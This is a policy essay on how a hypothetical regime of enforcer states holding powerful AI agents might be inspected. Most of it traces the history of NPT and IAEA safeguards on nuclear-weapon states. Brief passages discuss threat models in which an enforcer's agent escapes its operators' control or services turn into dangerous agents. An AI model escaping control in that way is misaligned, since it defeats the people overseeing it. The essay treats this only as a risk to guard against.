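# Inspecting the enforcers' own AI agents in a two-tier regime

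## What a two-tier AI regime is, and what there would be to inspect

A two-tier regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an international arrangement with one set of rules for a few states or bodies, the enforcers, and a stricter set for everyone else. The enforcers would keep powerful AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps and act in the world with little human direction. Everyone else would give up such agents or never get them. The enforcers would use their agents to find and stop any agent that someone built despite the ban. No such regime exists. If one did, the states without agents (non-holders) would presumably want some way of knowing what the enforcers' agents were doing.

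### Services and agents

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report of some 200 pages for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues for doing without such agents. Drexler saw that developers were building services, meaning systems that perform a task somebody wants in bounded time and with bounded resources. Writers on advanced AI had mostly pictured a single mind with aims of its own. His favourite example is a translation system, which might draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any human being has, because that knowledge improves its translations. It would still only turn one string of text into another, with no longer-term plans.

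Drexler argues that a large enough collection of services would amount to general intelligence, because one of the services would develop new ones. If no existing system could perform a task, that service would build one that could. Capability would then grow through increasingly automated research, without requiring an agent that rewrites itself. This would weaken the practical reasons for building a free-ranging agent, but not eliminate them.

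Drexler admits that the line between services and agents is blurry. In a 2018 talk with the same title, he was inclined to call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, does some planning and interacts with the world. A self-driving car meets these criteria, but it is also a service because its job is bounded. A ban would target the far end of the scale, where goals are open-ended and there is little supervision. Someone would have to define where that end begins, and every later inspection would depend on the wording.

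### Why a world of services might need defending

Drexler does not claim that a world of services is safe. Services that can build almost anything can build a dangerous agent. They can also help people who mean harm, and services wired together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The case Drexler finds particularly difficult is one where people deliberately build a highly adaptive system and give it an open-ended goal such as making money.

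The report's remedy is more services. Before any dangerous agent exists, AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulation, with the simulated physics set to favour the attackers, to find out what a comfortable margin of defence would be. Defenders would then deploy what had worked, with far more resources than an attacker could muster, and maintain physical surveillance and security from then on. The goal is what Drexler calls "impartial, genuinely defensive security services", which would protect even against agents whose makers had not joined any agreement.

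Drexler describes this as a sketch of a destination, and it sets aside the political questions. He does note that today's nominally defensive systems have offensive potential, since deterrence relies on offensive weapons, and that this feeds arms races. The report leaves open who should hold strong AI capabilities. Concentrating them would make central control easier, while dividing them among institutions would make those institutions more transparent to, and more dependent on, one another.

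That scheme does not give any privileged group its own agents. Drexler criticises a related idea, in which a single well-behaved superintelligent agent takes charge of the world. He argues that nobody could build one that others would trust, and that powerful actors would try to stop the attempt.

### How enforcers come into it

The enforcers are a later addition. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) argue that most safety research leaves a gap, because a method that makes one AI system safe does nothing about systems built elsewhere. To matter globally, the method needs a further mechanism, such as an international agreement. They rank Drexler's services among the approaches that would scale up most safely, because services could supply worldwide surveillance and a kind of "AI police" against rogue systems. But they doubt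 that services will remain tools. Following the essayist Gwern, they argue that a tool becomes more efficient when it can act on its own, so services could turn into dangerous agents or create them.

If agents beat services at open-ended work, a police force made of services may lose to the agents it is supposed to catch. Drexler's defences also have to be in place before anyone assembles an agent, but someone could use the same services to design one as soon as the services become available. The argument for enforcers starts from these two problems. Defenders need agents of their own, but each additional holder is another place from which an agent can leak, escape or attack a neighbour, so there should be few holders.

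The weakest step in the case for giving enforcers agents is the claim that services would lose. Drexler thinks security services could have arbitrarily large advantages in intelligence collection, planning and physical means, while humans still make the strategic choices, which seldom need machine speed. His view and the case for giving enforcers agents rest on opposite assumptions about relative strength.

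Of the possible watchmen Turchin and colleagues describe, the most ambitious is the "AI Nanny", proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. This system would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a great many robots, and it would keep order while people worked on the harder problems. They suggest it could come about if most of the world joined peacefully and then brought in the remaining "rogue states" by force. They compare this to how a coalition of nuclear-armed states now deals with countries that try to build their own bomb. Such an arrangement would be very nearly a two-tier regime.

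Two other proposals distinguish between states that join and states that don't. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would restrict non-participating states' access to the most advanced AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have members limit their own frontier research and aim their non-proliferation efforts mainly at non-members. A two-tier regime would instead divide its own members, and those in the upper tier would keep what they deny to the rest.

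### What an inspector might check

Inspection is one tool of verification, which means judging whether a party keeps its commitments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a verification mechanism as something that gives one party "greater confidence that the other is following the agreed-upon rules". For enforcers, it matters which rules are being verified. They could promise to use their agents only for defence, to pass them to nobody, and to keep them under control, and evidence that they are keeping one of these promises does little to show whether they are keeping the others.

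Non-holders would care most about the promise of defensive use, which means using an agent only to detect, block or disable prohibited agents. People will argue about what this covers. Non-holders have given up the means to answer an attack in kind, so they would be the natural victims if an enforcer used its agents to spy, sabotage or coerce. Rival enforcers would want the same promise because they are military rivals. Even Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which tentatively backs a joint international project to build human-level AI, lists concentration and abuse of power among the project's risks. An inspector who looked only at agents could miss an offensive programme built out of AI services. Asked in the 2018 talk whether a state could take over the world using such services alone, Drexler answered "Maybe so", though he called the attempt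 very risky.

Inspectors would also need to check whether an enforcer had passed its systems to others. A trained system is software, and as Drexler points out, its competence can spread as easily as a file can be downloaded. An enforcer that gave a copy to an ally would still have the original, so an inventory of its systems would not reveal the transfer. Fellow enforcers would want assurance that no copies had been passed on, because each extra holder weakens their position and adds to their work. Non-holders would want it too, especially any whose hostile neighbour is friendly with an enforcer. Theft and the spread of know-how matter as much as deliberate transfers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses securing algorithms and data as well as finished models, and cites as precedent the American "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapon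 design is classified by default.

Control is a separate concern, because even an honest holder's agent may stop doing what its operators intend, or may never quite have done it. An enforcer's agent that escaped control would be the kind of rogue agent the regime exists to stop, and probably a stronger one than any amateur could build. Turchin and colleagues report a similar objection to the AI Nanny from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who argued that making the Nanny safe would mean first solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Everyone, including the enforcer's own government and citizens, has an interest in assurance that the agent is under control. An enforcer might therefore welcome some outside help with this, although it would be reluctant to reveal a weakness.

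An enforcer that controls and secures its agents well could still turn them on a rival, and even a well-intentioned enforcer could have a copy of an agent stolen. A regime that offered "inspection of enforcers" without saying which promise it covered might satisfy one audience and leave another as worried as before.

Whatever the promise, enforcers would be among the states best able to cheat, because the regime would let them hold the most capable agents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on subverting verification. It calls for measures that make cheating harder by multiple orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than a hundred times as long. States that join an agreement might also cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial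 Superintelligence* counts covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the main ways its own scheme might fail.

### The nuclear precedent

The obvious precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and divides its members into two classes. The weapon states are those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties are non-weapon states. Under Article I, weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help non-weapon states acquire them. Under Article II, non-weapon states undertake not to receive or make them. Article III requires non-weapon states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful nuclear activities. Safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy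 Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that this material is not going into weapons. Weapon states have no matching duty, but according to the Arms Control Association, all five have signed voluntary-offer agreements that let the IAEA apply safeguards at selected civilian facilities. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

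Two features of the treaty are relevant to AI. First, the weapon states promise in Article I not to transfer their weapons, which is close to what an AI enforcer would promise about its agents, but Article III provides no inspection of the weapon states to check that promise. Second, the treaty gives the weapon states no policing job. They have their status because they tested a weapon before a cutoff date, and Article VI points, at least on paper, towards a world in which that status no longer matters. AI enforcers would have their privilege because of their policing job, so non-holders could fairly ask whether they were doing that job and nothing else.

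### Where things stand in December 2026

Access to the strongest AI models is unequal, and companies and one government have arranged this largely between themselves. No treaty creates an AI enforcer tier, and the US–China talks of 2026 have not produced one.

In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public because of the danger it posed to computer security. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), a commentator's post, traces the federal order on AI issued that June to this decision. Governments wanted to use the model, and on 1 June the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A private company was therefore negotiating with public authorities over who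 could use a model withheld from the public.

The order followed a day later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls for a classified process to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and has the director of the National Security Agency determine which are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The stated purpose is largely defensive. Another section tells officials to help agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals and community banks, get security tools that may include the covered models. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, though Mondaq's *New executive order sets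 voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warned that staying out could invite national security scrutiny and damage a developer's reputation, which might make participation nearly compulsory.

Under the order, the government gets early access to powerful models for defence, on terms that protect the developers' secrets and limit how officials use the models. The terms include no role for an outside inspector. The arrangement falls well short of an enforcer tier, because the order denies nothing to other countries and gives no one the job of hunting rogue agents.

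If enforcers ever come into being, the rest of the world would have three broad options for dealing with their AI. It could rely on their word without inspection, insist that they accept the same inspection as everyone else, or settle for something in between, in which enforcers inspect one another or open only part of what they hold to inspection.

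## How the nuclear-weapon states avoided full inspection

Diplomats negotiated the wording of the NPT's Article III, which requires only non-weapon states to accept safeguards, during 1967 and the first weeks of 1968. The U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), an internal history that stayed secret for about half a century, records the bargaining in detail. It is based on American cables and memoranda, so it is a better guide to American thinking than to Soviet thinking.

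### Inspection for one class of state

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which originated most American policy on the treaty, distinguished two classes of state from early on. In May 1964 its director, William Foster, proposed that non-nuclear nations accept IAEA safeguards on their peaceful nuclear activities, but proposed nothing equivalent for the nuclear powers. The safeguards article that American diplomats showed to selected allies at the start of 1967 made the same distinction.

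The Americans wanted inspectors in place before many countries were producing plutonium in quantity, and they saw the treaty as the only foreseeable chance to do this. They also expected safeguards to calm suspicion between neighbours. Soviet negotiators cared less about safeguards and said they could accept a treaty without them, but they would not accept inspection of the Soviet Union. Foster told the NATO allies in April 1967 that the Soviets were "completely obstinate" about this, whereas safeguards would be no hardship for the United States.

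Soviet obstinacy only partly explains the exemption. American drafts had exempted the nuclear powers from safeguards since at least 1964, and American officials treated a demand for equal safeguards as a danger to the treaty. They expected India, Sweden or others to block the safeguards article in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva, perhaps by insisting that safeguards cover nuclear nations too. They therefore hoped to settle it privately first. Sweden did ask for the same safeguards on every state, and India's ambassador told Foster that one-sided safeguards were discriminatory. West Germany suggested a preamble making safeguards applicable to all nuclear activities in all countries. The Americans declined, saying the Soviets would never agree.

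They were also reluctant to draw attention to the gap. In September 1967 the negotiators were arguing over whether safeguards would follow a non-weapon state's nuclear activities into France, a nuclear power. The history from the U.S. Department of State (2018) records that the American delegation could have added words making clear that safeguards would not, but preferred vaguer language because the explicit version "would raise awkward questions about unsafeguarded activities in nuclear-weapon countries".

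### What the industrial states feared

The best-known objection to Article III is that inspectors would steal industrial secrets. In 1967 this was mainly a West German worry. The American ambassador in Bonn predicted in February that the Germans would bring up espionage by East European inspectors, and Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, discussed the risk with Foster the following month. Foster replied that a host country could object to the nationalities on an inspection team, and that inspectors needed to follow only the fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that could fuel a bomb. He added that inspection was not very intrusive, since two men had inspected the Yankee reactor in the United States in two days. The German science minister asked whether an inspection system could be automated and "depersonalized", and the Americans added a paragraph on research towards this to their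 draft preamble. Vice President Hubert Humphrey liked the idea of "black boxes" but thought the Germans were exaggerating the risk, since most of the information was already published.

The German government had a second complaint, shared by Italy, that more machinery could not fix. Germany, Italy and France all belonged to Euratom, the European nuclear community, which ran its own inspections. Under the proposed article, IAEA inspectors would visit German and Italian plants but not French ones. According to the U.S. Department of State, a senior Italian diplomat warned that France might use this exemption to attract nuclear investment. His American counterpart doubted that investment would move for that reason, and neither seems to have offered any figures.

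Italy was more concerned about its rank. Its ambassador said in February 1967 that the treaty could leave Italy and similar countries in permanent inferiority, especially if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that anyone who wanted to abolish discrimination between nuclear and non-nuclear countries was rejecting non-proliferation. Rusk was right about the weapons themselves, but he did not explain why inspectors should visit an Italian power station and not a French one.

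Japan's position changed during 1967. Early in the year, its diplomats liked the safeguards article and wanted to strengthen it with a ban on nuclear exports to countries outside the treaty. By September, the Japanese ambassador in Geneva was reporting that industry disliked the IAEA's existing rules. Companies feared that a new Soviet draft would freeze those rules in place and let the Soviets demand inspection of every facility, when checking the flow of material would be enough. Canada argued that it would be at a commercial disadvantage if it accepted IAEA safeguards while its competitors did not, but indicated that it might be satisfied if the United States and Britain accepted them as well.

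### Johnson's offer

ACDA had already proposed to other departments on 21 February 1967, the day the Geneva committee reconvened, that the United States offer to put its own peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. According to the U.S. Department of State, the offer was meant to make safeguards more acceptable to the non-nuclear countries. Leading members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy approved.

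In March the Americans asked the British to join them. The Americans said they would hold back facilities for military and security reasons, as well as uranium enrichment plants, because opening those plants might spread the technology. AI enforcers could similarly argue that showing an agent to inspectors is a way of spreading it.

President Lyndon Johnson made the offer public on 2 December 1967, in a speech quoted at length in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013). He said the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He promised that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the IAEA could extend them to every American nuclear activity except "those with direct national security significance". He made no separate exception for enrichment. Britain made a similar statement two days later.

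The offer seems to have eased complaints of discrimination somewhat without settling the safeguards article. Brandt thought it brought "equality and mutuality of controls" significantly closer. The Italian president welcomed it, and Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, sent Johnson a cordial letter. Canada had said in September that it would reconsider its objections in return for public undertakings of this kind. Yet at a NATO meeting on 6 December, West Germany was still asking for assurances that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory, and Italy had reservations about every draft under discussion. The remaining dispute, which the offer did nothing to resolve, was largely about Euratom.

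Some American officials wanted to drop the article. Philip Farley of the State Department argued that month that it gave only "marginal additional assurance", because it covered declared facilities and would not catch clandestine work. He found it incongruous for the two superpowers to hold up a treaty over a provision that neither needed for its own security. ACDA replied that non-nuclear countries needed safeguards to be sure of their rivals, and that Egypt, for example, would keep suspecting Israel until someone inspected Israeli facilities. It also hoped the Soviets would come under pressure to accept inspection themselves.

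ACDA's argument concerns non-weapon states watching one another. Johnson's offer was meant to share a burden, not to reassure non-weapon states about the conduct of weapon states. Non-holders in an AI regime would need that reassurance, because the enforcer is the party they would most want to check.

The negotiators also avoided defining defence. In January 1967 the West German ambassador asked whether a European community could own anti-ballistic missiles, which at the time carried nuclear warheads. Foster answered that under the treaty there was no such thing as a purely defensive weapon, and that these missiles would face the same restrictions as any other. A regime that lets enforcers keep AI agents because the agents are for defence would have to define the term.

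On 18 January 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a complete draft treaty to the Geneva committee. Johnson (1968), in *Statement by the President on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, welcomed its "agreed safeguards article". That article required only non-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own activities, though it barred all parties from supplying nuclear material or equipment to a non-weapon state unless safeguards applied.

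### Five separate bargains

Turning Johnson's promise into a legal text took years. The IAEA's board approved the American agreement in September 1976, as President Carter noted in his message on it, and the agreement came into force in 1980.

The IAEA publishes these agreements as information circulars (INFCIRCs). Britain's came first (INFCIRC/263, 1978), followed by those of the United States (INFCIRC/288, 1980), France (INFCIRC/290, 1981), the Soviet Union (INFCIRC/327, 1985) and China (INFCIRC/369, 1989). France and China made their offers before joining the NPT in 1992. Euratom was a party to the original British agreement, so Britain needed a new one when it left Euratom. INFCIRC/951 replaced the original at the end of 2020.

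According to Hibbs, all five preambles present the agreement as a way of encouraging universal acceptance of safeguards. The agreements differ more in what they cover. The American and British texts give the IAEA access, at least in theory, to everything civil unless national security is involved, much as Johnson described. The French, Russian and Chinese texts are narrower and leave more to what the government chooses to offer. Adams (2017), in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements*, wrote from inside the State Department that the differences among the five are not widely understood. ACDA's hope about Soviet inspection came partly true eighteen years later, on terms the Soviet Union set.

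### How a voluntary offer works

A nuclear-weapon state begins by offering the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, according to *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA explainer by Liou. Britain's list covers its civil nuclear fuel cycle. The British regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, explains in its *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that it sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer. The agency therefore receives some paperwork on British sites that its inspectors never visit.

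The IAEA then selects facilities from the list, or selects none. It has usually wanted a specific reason to select one. Hibbs repeatedly asked the agency about this while Mohamed ElBaradei was director general, from 1997 to 2009, and it always answered that it would add safeguards in a weapon state only if there was a specific benefit or a member state would pay. The agency was reluctant partly because of the expense and partly because inspectors expected to learn little.

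The reasons for the exceptions varied, but in several cases somebody other than the IAEA had a use for the inspection. The United States paid the IAEA to verify the dilution of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel. In China, the agency inspected one of two enrichment plants supplied by Russia because the supply agreement called for it. It safeguarded plutonium in France and Britain because some commercial reprocessing contracts required it. Liou adds a practical motive for inspecting material that a weapon state ships to a non-weapon state, which is that the material is easier to check and seal before it leaves.

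The agency does much the same work at the facilities it selects as it does anywhere else. Inspectors compare the operator's accounts with the material on site, and use seals and other equipment to track the material between visits.

ONR notes that Britain may also withdraw material from safeguards, or remove a whole facility, for reasons of national security. The IAEA looks for undeclared withdrawals, which would breach the agreement, but a declared withdrawal complies with it even if the material is going to a weapons plant.

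By contrast, every non-weapon state must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The state declares all its nuclear material in peaceful use, and the IAEA must ensure that safeguards apply to all of it.

| | Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Voluntary-offer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All nuclear material in all the state's peaceful activities | Civil material and facilities that the state offers |
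| Who chooses | Neither side: the state must declare everything, and the IAEA must safeguard it | The state draws up the list; the IAEA selects from it and may select nothing |
| Right of withdrawal | None for weapons; special arrangements for permitted military uses such as submarine fuel | The state may withdraw material or facilities, for example for national security |
| What the IAEA can conclude | That declared material stayed in peaceful use; with an Additional Protocol and a completed evaluation, that all nuclear material did | That material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreement allows |

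The submarine exception leaves a gap for military secrets even in the stricter agreement. Brazil is building a nuclear-powered submarine and has to negotiate a special procedure with the IAEA. Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) describes their talks on a procedure that would protect sensitive design and operational information while letting the agency keep doing its job. A weapon state doesn't need such a procedure because it can leave its naval fuel off the list of what the IAEA may inspect.

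### The Additional Protocols

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA concluded from its experience in Iraq that checking only declared material could miss an entire hidden programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. The protocol requires a state to report much more about its nuclear activities and gives inspectors "complementary access" to look for signs of undeclared work. According to Liou, the model text lets inspectors enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, visit related research that involves no nuclear material, and take environmental samples.

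The board wrote the model for non-weapon states, many of which strongly criticized it during the negotiations. The United States agreed to a protocol of its own in 1998 as a show of goodwill, according to Hibbs in *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review*. Johnson had made the same move thirty years earlier, and both were slow to take effect. Opposition in Congress and a lack of support within George W. Bush's administration delayed the 1998 protocol until 2009. By then China (2002), France and Britain (both 2004) and Russia (2007) had theirs in force.

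The five protocols differ in how much access they give inspectors. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace finds that the American protocol has complementary-access provisions similar to those of a non-weapon state, and that the United States was the first weapon state to accept such terms. France and Britain allow limited complementary access. The Chinese and Russian protocols deal with supplying information and do not provide for complementary access, so an inspector who reads something puzzling in a Chinese declaration has no right under the protocol to visit the site.

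Even the American text allows less inspection than it first appears to. Hibbs emphasizes that it excludes anything the government considers significant to national security, and that a subsidiary arrangement limits what inspectors can see near sensitive places. This is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect secrets. The Bush administration told the IAEA in advance that it would use its right to restrict access. It also said that it understood safeguards in the United States as a way to help develop and apply safeguards in non-weapon states, and explicitly not as a way to account for American nuclear material.

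That position has some logic. Complementary access exists to uncover undeclared nuclear work, which in a non-weapon state may be evidence of a secret bomb. A weapon state is allowed to have secret bomb factories, so finding one would not show that it had broken its commitments. An AI enforcer that had promised to use its agents only for defence would be in a different position, because an undeclared agent could be evidence of a broken promise. If its inspection agreement copied the American protocol, inspectors would have a right of entry, but not to the places where they would be most likely to find such an agent.

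### Ten facilities

An annex to the IAEA's annual report lists the facilities under safeguards. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace reproduces the 2024 entries for the weapon states, which cover ten facilities.

| State | Complementary access | Facilities on the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| China | None | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant |
| France | Limited | 1 fuel fabrication plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant |
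| Russia | None | 1 storage facility |
| United Kingdom | Limited | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage facilities |
| United States | Similar to a non-weapon state, with a national-security exclusion | 1 storage facility |

Worldwide, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. Even a broad offer leads to little inspection if the agency has little reason to accept it. The United States made the broadest offer and has the most generous protocol, yet only one of its facilities is under safeguards. It runs more power reactors than any other country, and none of them is under safeguards.

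The count exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The figure of 1,300 includes minor locations outside nuclear facilities, while some of the ten are large and sensitive plants. The British stores also hold a great deal of plutonium. France had seventeen facilities subject to regular IAEA inspection in 2024, and the agency selected three of them, the reprocessing plant at La Hague, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and the fuel plant at Marcoule. Its inspectors made ten visits, totalling 61 person-days. The British regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its own reporting period. These figures come from the French and British authorities because the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in each weapon state.

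Euratom also inspects French civil nuclear material, as it did British material until Britain left. A French civil reactor that the IAEA does not inspect is therefore still subject to outside checks, unlike one in Russia or China.

India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but never signed the NPT, also have facilities under IAEA safeguards. The same annex lists sixteen in India, more than in the five recognised nuclear-weapon states combined, and ten in Pakistan. Both countries' agreements cover particular facilities and items, and neither country claims to have opened its weapons programme to inspection.

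### What the yearly conclusion covers

Every year the IAEA issues a single conclusion about all five weapon states. For 2024, it concluded that nuclear material in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities or had been withdrawn from safeguards" as the agreements provide. It found no indication that any state had withdrawn such material without declaring it.

This conclusion covers only the material in ten facilities. It does not cover military stocks, the Article I promise, or the civil plants that the governments left off their lists or the IAEA did not select. Because of the word "or", the conclusion would be true whether a government had withdrawn nothing all year or had declared and withdrawn everything it could. A reader cannot tell from the wording which happened.

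The IAEA is more definite about India, Israel and Pakistan, where it concluded that safeguarded material, facilities and other items "remained in peaceful activities", without adding an alternative. It can go further for non-weapon states, though it often does not. In 2024 it concluded that *all* nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities. It can draw that conclusion only where an Additional Protocol is in force and it has finished looking for undeclared work. For another 92 states with comprehensive agreements, it concluded only that declared material had remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion about 15 more, whose agreements contain an outdated exemption for countries with little or no nuclear material.

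Full inspection also leaves gaps in non-weapon states, but these arise because the IAEA has unfinished work or lacks a legal power that the state could still grant. In a weapon state, the IAEA has never been responsible for vouching for everything. If inspectors reported on an AI enforcer as the IAEA reports on weapon states, they would say that the agents at the data centres they had selected from the enforcer's list either were in defensive use or had been taken off the list. Non-holders would want to know where the agents taken off the list had gone.

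## The case for leaving enforcers uninspected

The nuclear-weapon states escaped inspection partly because of Soviet obstinacy, but better arguments exist for exempting them, and most of these apply to AI in some form. A defender of uninspected enforcers could argue that inspectors would learn little, that inspections would be expensive, and that great powers would not sign a treaty requiring them. Governments already refuse much milder limits on how they use AI for security.

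### What an inspector would find

A secret bomb factory would break a non-weapon state's central promise but not a weapon state's, so inspectors have less to look for in a weapon state. Hibbs judges that safeguarding one more plant or batch of material in a weapon state would usually have "minimal or even zero" value.

In the AI version of this argument, finding a powerful agent in an enforcer's data centre would only confirm what everyone already knew, while inspecting a non-holder's data centre might uncover a real violation. Skilled inspectors will be scarce, so on this view they should inspect non-holders.

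Hibbs also supplies the main objection. He thinks safeguards in weapon states would be worth more if they covered all peaceful nuclear activity. When the IAEA watches one plant out of many, a government that wants civil material for weapons can take it from another plant. If the agency watched all of them, it could assure other countries that no civil material was going to the military. If the nuclear powers agreed to stop producing material for weapons, as President Clinton proposed in 1993, Hibbs thinks the value of safeguards would be "indisputable", because inspectors would have a promise to check. Inspection of weapon states has been worth little largely because those states have made few promises that inspectors could check. An enforcer that had promised to use its agents only for defence would be closer to a state under Clinton's proposed ban.

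The defender's best reply is that AI has no equivalent of "all peaceful activity". Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that nuclear technology has hard physical lines between peaceful and military use. A power station can run on fuel that is not enriched to bomb grade, and US agreements with nearly fifty countries rely on this. In AI, they write, "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems". A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. An inspector might have to follow everything an enforcer's agents did to get the complete coverage Hibbs has in mind, since the next instruction could turn a defensive agent to another purpose.

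This is a serious reply, but it shows that useful inspection would be difficult, not that inspection would be useless. It also makes the burden of inspection more important.

### What inspection would cost

After Clinton's proposal, the IAEA estimated internally that safeguarding all civil nuclear activity in the weapon states would cost more than twice its yearly safeguards budget, according to Hibbs. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory, an American research centre, made a broader estimate covering about 875 locations in eight countries (the five weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel). It put the work at 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, or 40 for each location, when the IAEA's existing requirement was 8,200 in total. By 2013, people in Vienna were telling Hibbs that verifying a production ban might cost three times the safeguards budget, perhaps over $300 million a year.

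Numbers like these help explain why the agency, under ElBaradei, was reluctant to add inspections in weapon states. Even governments that wanted more inspection wanted to limit the cost. The 2010 NPT review conference called for wider safeguards in the weapon states "in the most economic and practical way possible".

But $300 million a year, the cost of policing a worldwide production ban, is not much to a government that can afford the world's most powerful AI. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) put the cost of computing power for many frontier systems at around $100 million each at the time, so $300 million would have covered about three.

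The IAEA has had trouble getting its members to pay. In June 2013, its board of 35 governors met and failed to approve a budget. Hibbs found that most advanced countries did not want to increase safeguards spending significantly, and neither did developing countries with little to inspect. A few rich members, led by the United States and other nuclear-weapon states, were already topping up the budget voluntarily. One governor complained that this threatened the agency's impartiality, which is a fair worry when the donors are also being inspected.

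Hibbs suggests that the IAEA might consider charging each state according to how much verification it needs. An AI regime could charge this way from the start by making a compulsory fee a condition of being an enforcer. An enforcer could threaten to withhold a voluntary contribution whenever inspectors annoyed it, but withholding a compulsory fee would break the agreement.

No estimate comparable to Brookhaven's seems to exist for AI, so it is hard to say whether inspecting software would be cheaper. An enforcer might run its agents from a few large data centres instead of hundreds of sites, and inspectors could use software to read most of the records. But nuclear inspectors know that a kilogram of plutonium missing from one store must be somewhere else, and software inspectors would have no such check because anyone can copy software.

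The type of rule also affects how easily inspectors can catch violations. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that it is comparatively easy to catch violations of a flat ban, such as one on all computing above a certain number of operations per second. If the rule instead separates acceptable from unacceptable uses of the same computers, inspectors are more likely to notice a violation too late. Enforcers would need this second kind of rule, because they would be allowed both the computers and the agents. Inspectors might be able to count an enforcer's agents easily, but it would be much harder to judge what the agents were for, which is what non-holders would most want to know.

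Even so, the bill would probably be small beside the cost of the agents. Of the arguments for exempting enforcers, cost seems the weakest.

### What great powers will sign

Even a treaty with the strictest inspections can achieve nothing if the states that matter don't join. Emery‑Xu and colleagues make the fullest argument for accepting unequal terms, with a model they call "NPT+". A few powers would keep the dangerous technology, stop it from spreading, and agree on norms for using it. All other states would receive compensation, which could include remote access to advanced AI through an interface that lets them send requests to a system without having a copy of it.

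The model is meant to avoid intrusive verification of the leading states. Tracking goods that cross borders is less invasive than monitoring activity inside a country, and violators are easier to identify when only a few states hold a technology. These states can also learn a good deal by spying on one another. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that major powers might need to disclose little more than their military doctrines. Powerful states find such terms attractive because the terms protect their lead. Cheating is also less alarming under such terms, since the tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons changes the balance of power much less than the first.

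The alternative they consider is "verifiable limits", meaning monitored restrictions on developing or using AI that would also bind the great powers. They doubt that great powers would accept these. In a list of arms-control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century, they found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

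They explain away the apparent exceptions. States gave up biological weapons in a convention with no verification provisions, at a time when nuclear weapons did the same job better, and the Soviet Union violated it anyway. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in space, where few people thought they would be militarily effective and violations would be easy to see. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences that did not yet work well enough to alter the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once they began to look viable. An enforcer's agents would belong to the category that great powers have refused to limit, because the reason for letting enforcers keep them would be that nothing weaker could do the job.

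This history is less direct evidence against inspecting enforcers than it looks, though. Those treaties asked states to give up or restrict weapons. An enforcer would sacrifice less, since it would keep its agents and let somebody check how it was using them. However, Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that major powers have refused invasive monitoring because they see it as a security risk in itself, partly since a cyber weapon loses most of its value once others know about it.

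They also argue that detecting a violation may not be enough. Inspectors must catch it early enough for other states to stop it before the balance of power shifts, and in a two-tier regime the enforcers would normally be the ones to stop it. If the violator were itself an enforcer, non-holders might receive an accurate and timely report of the abuse and be unable to act on it.

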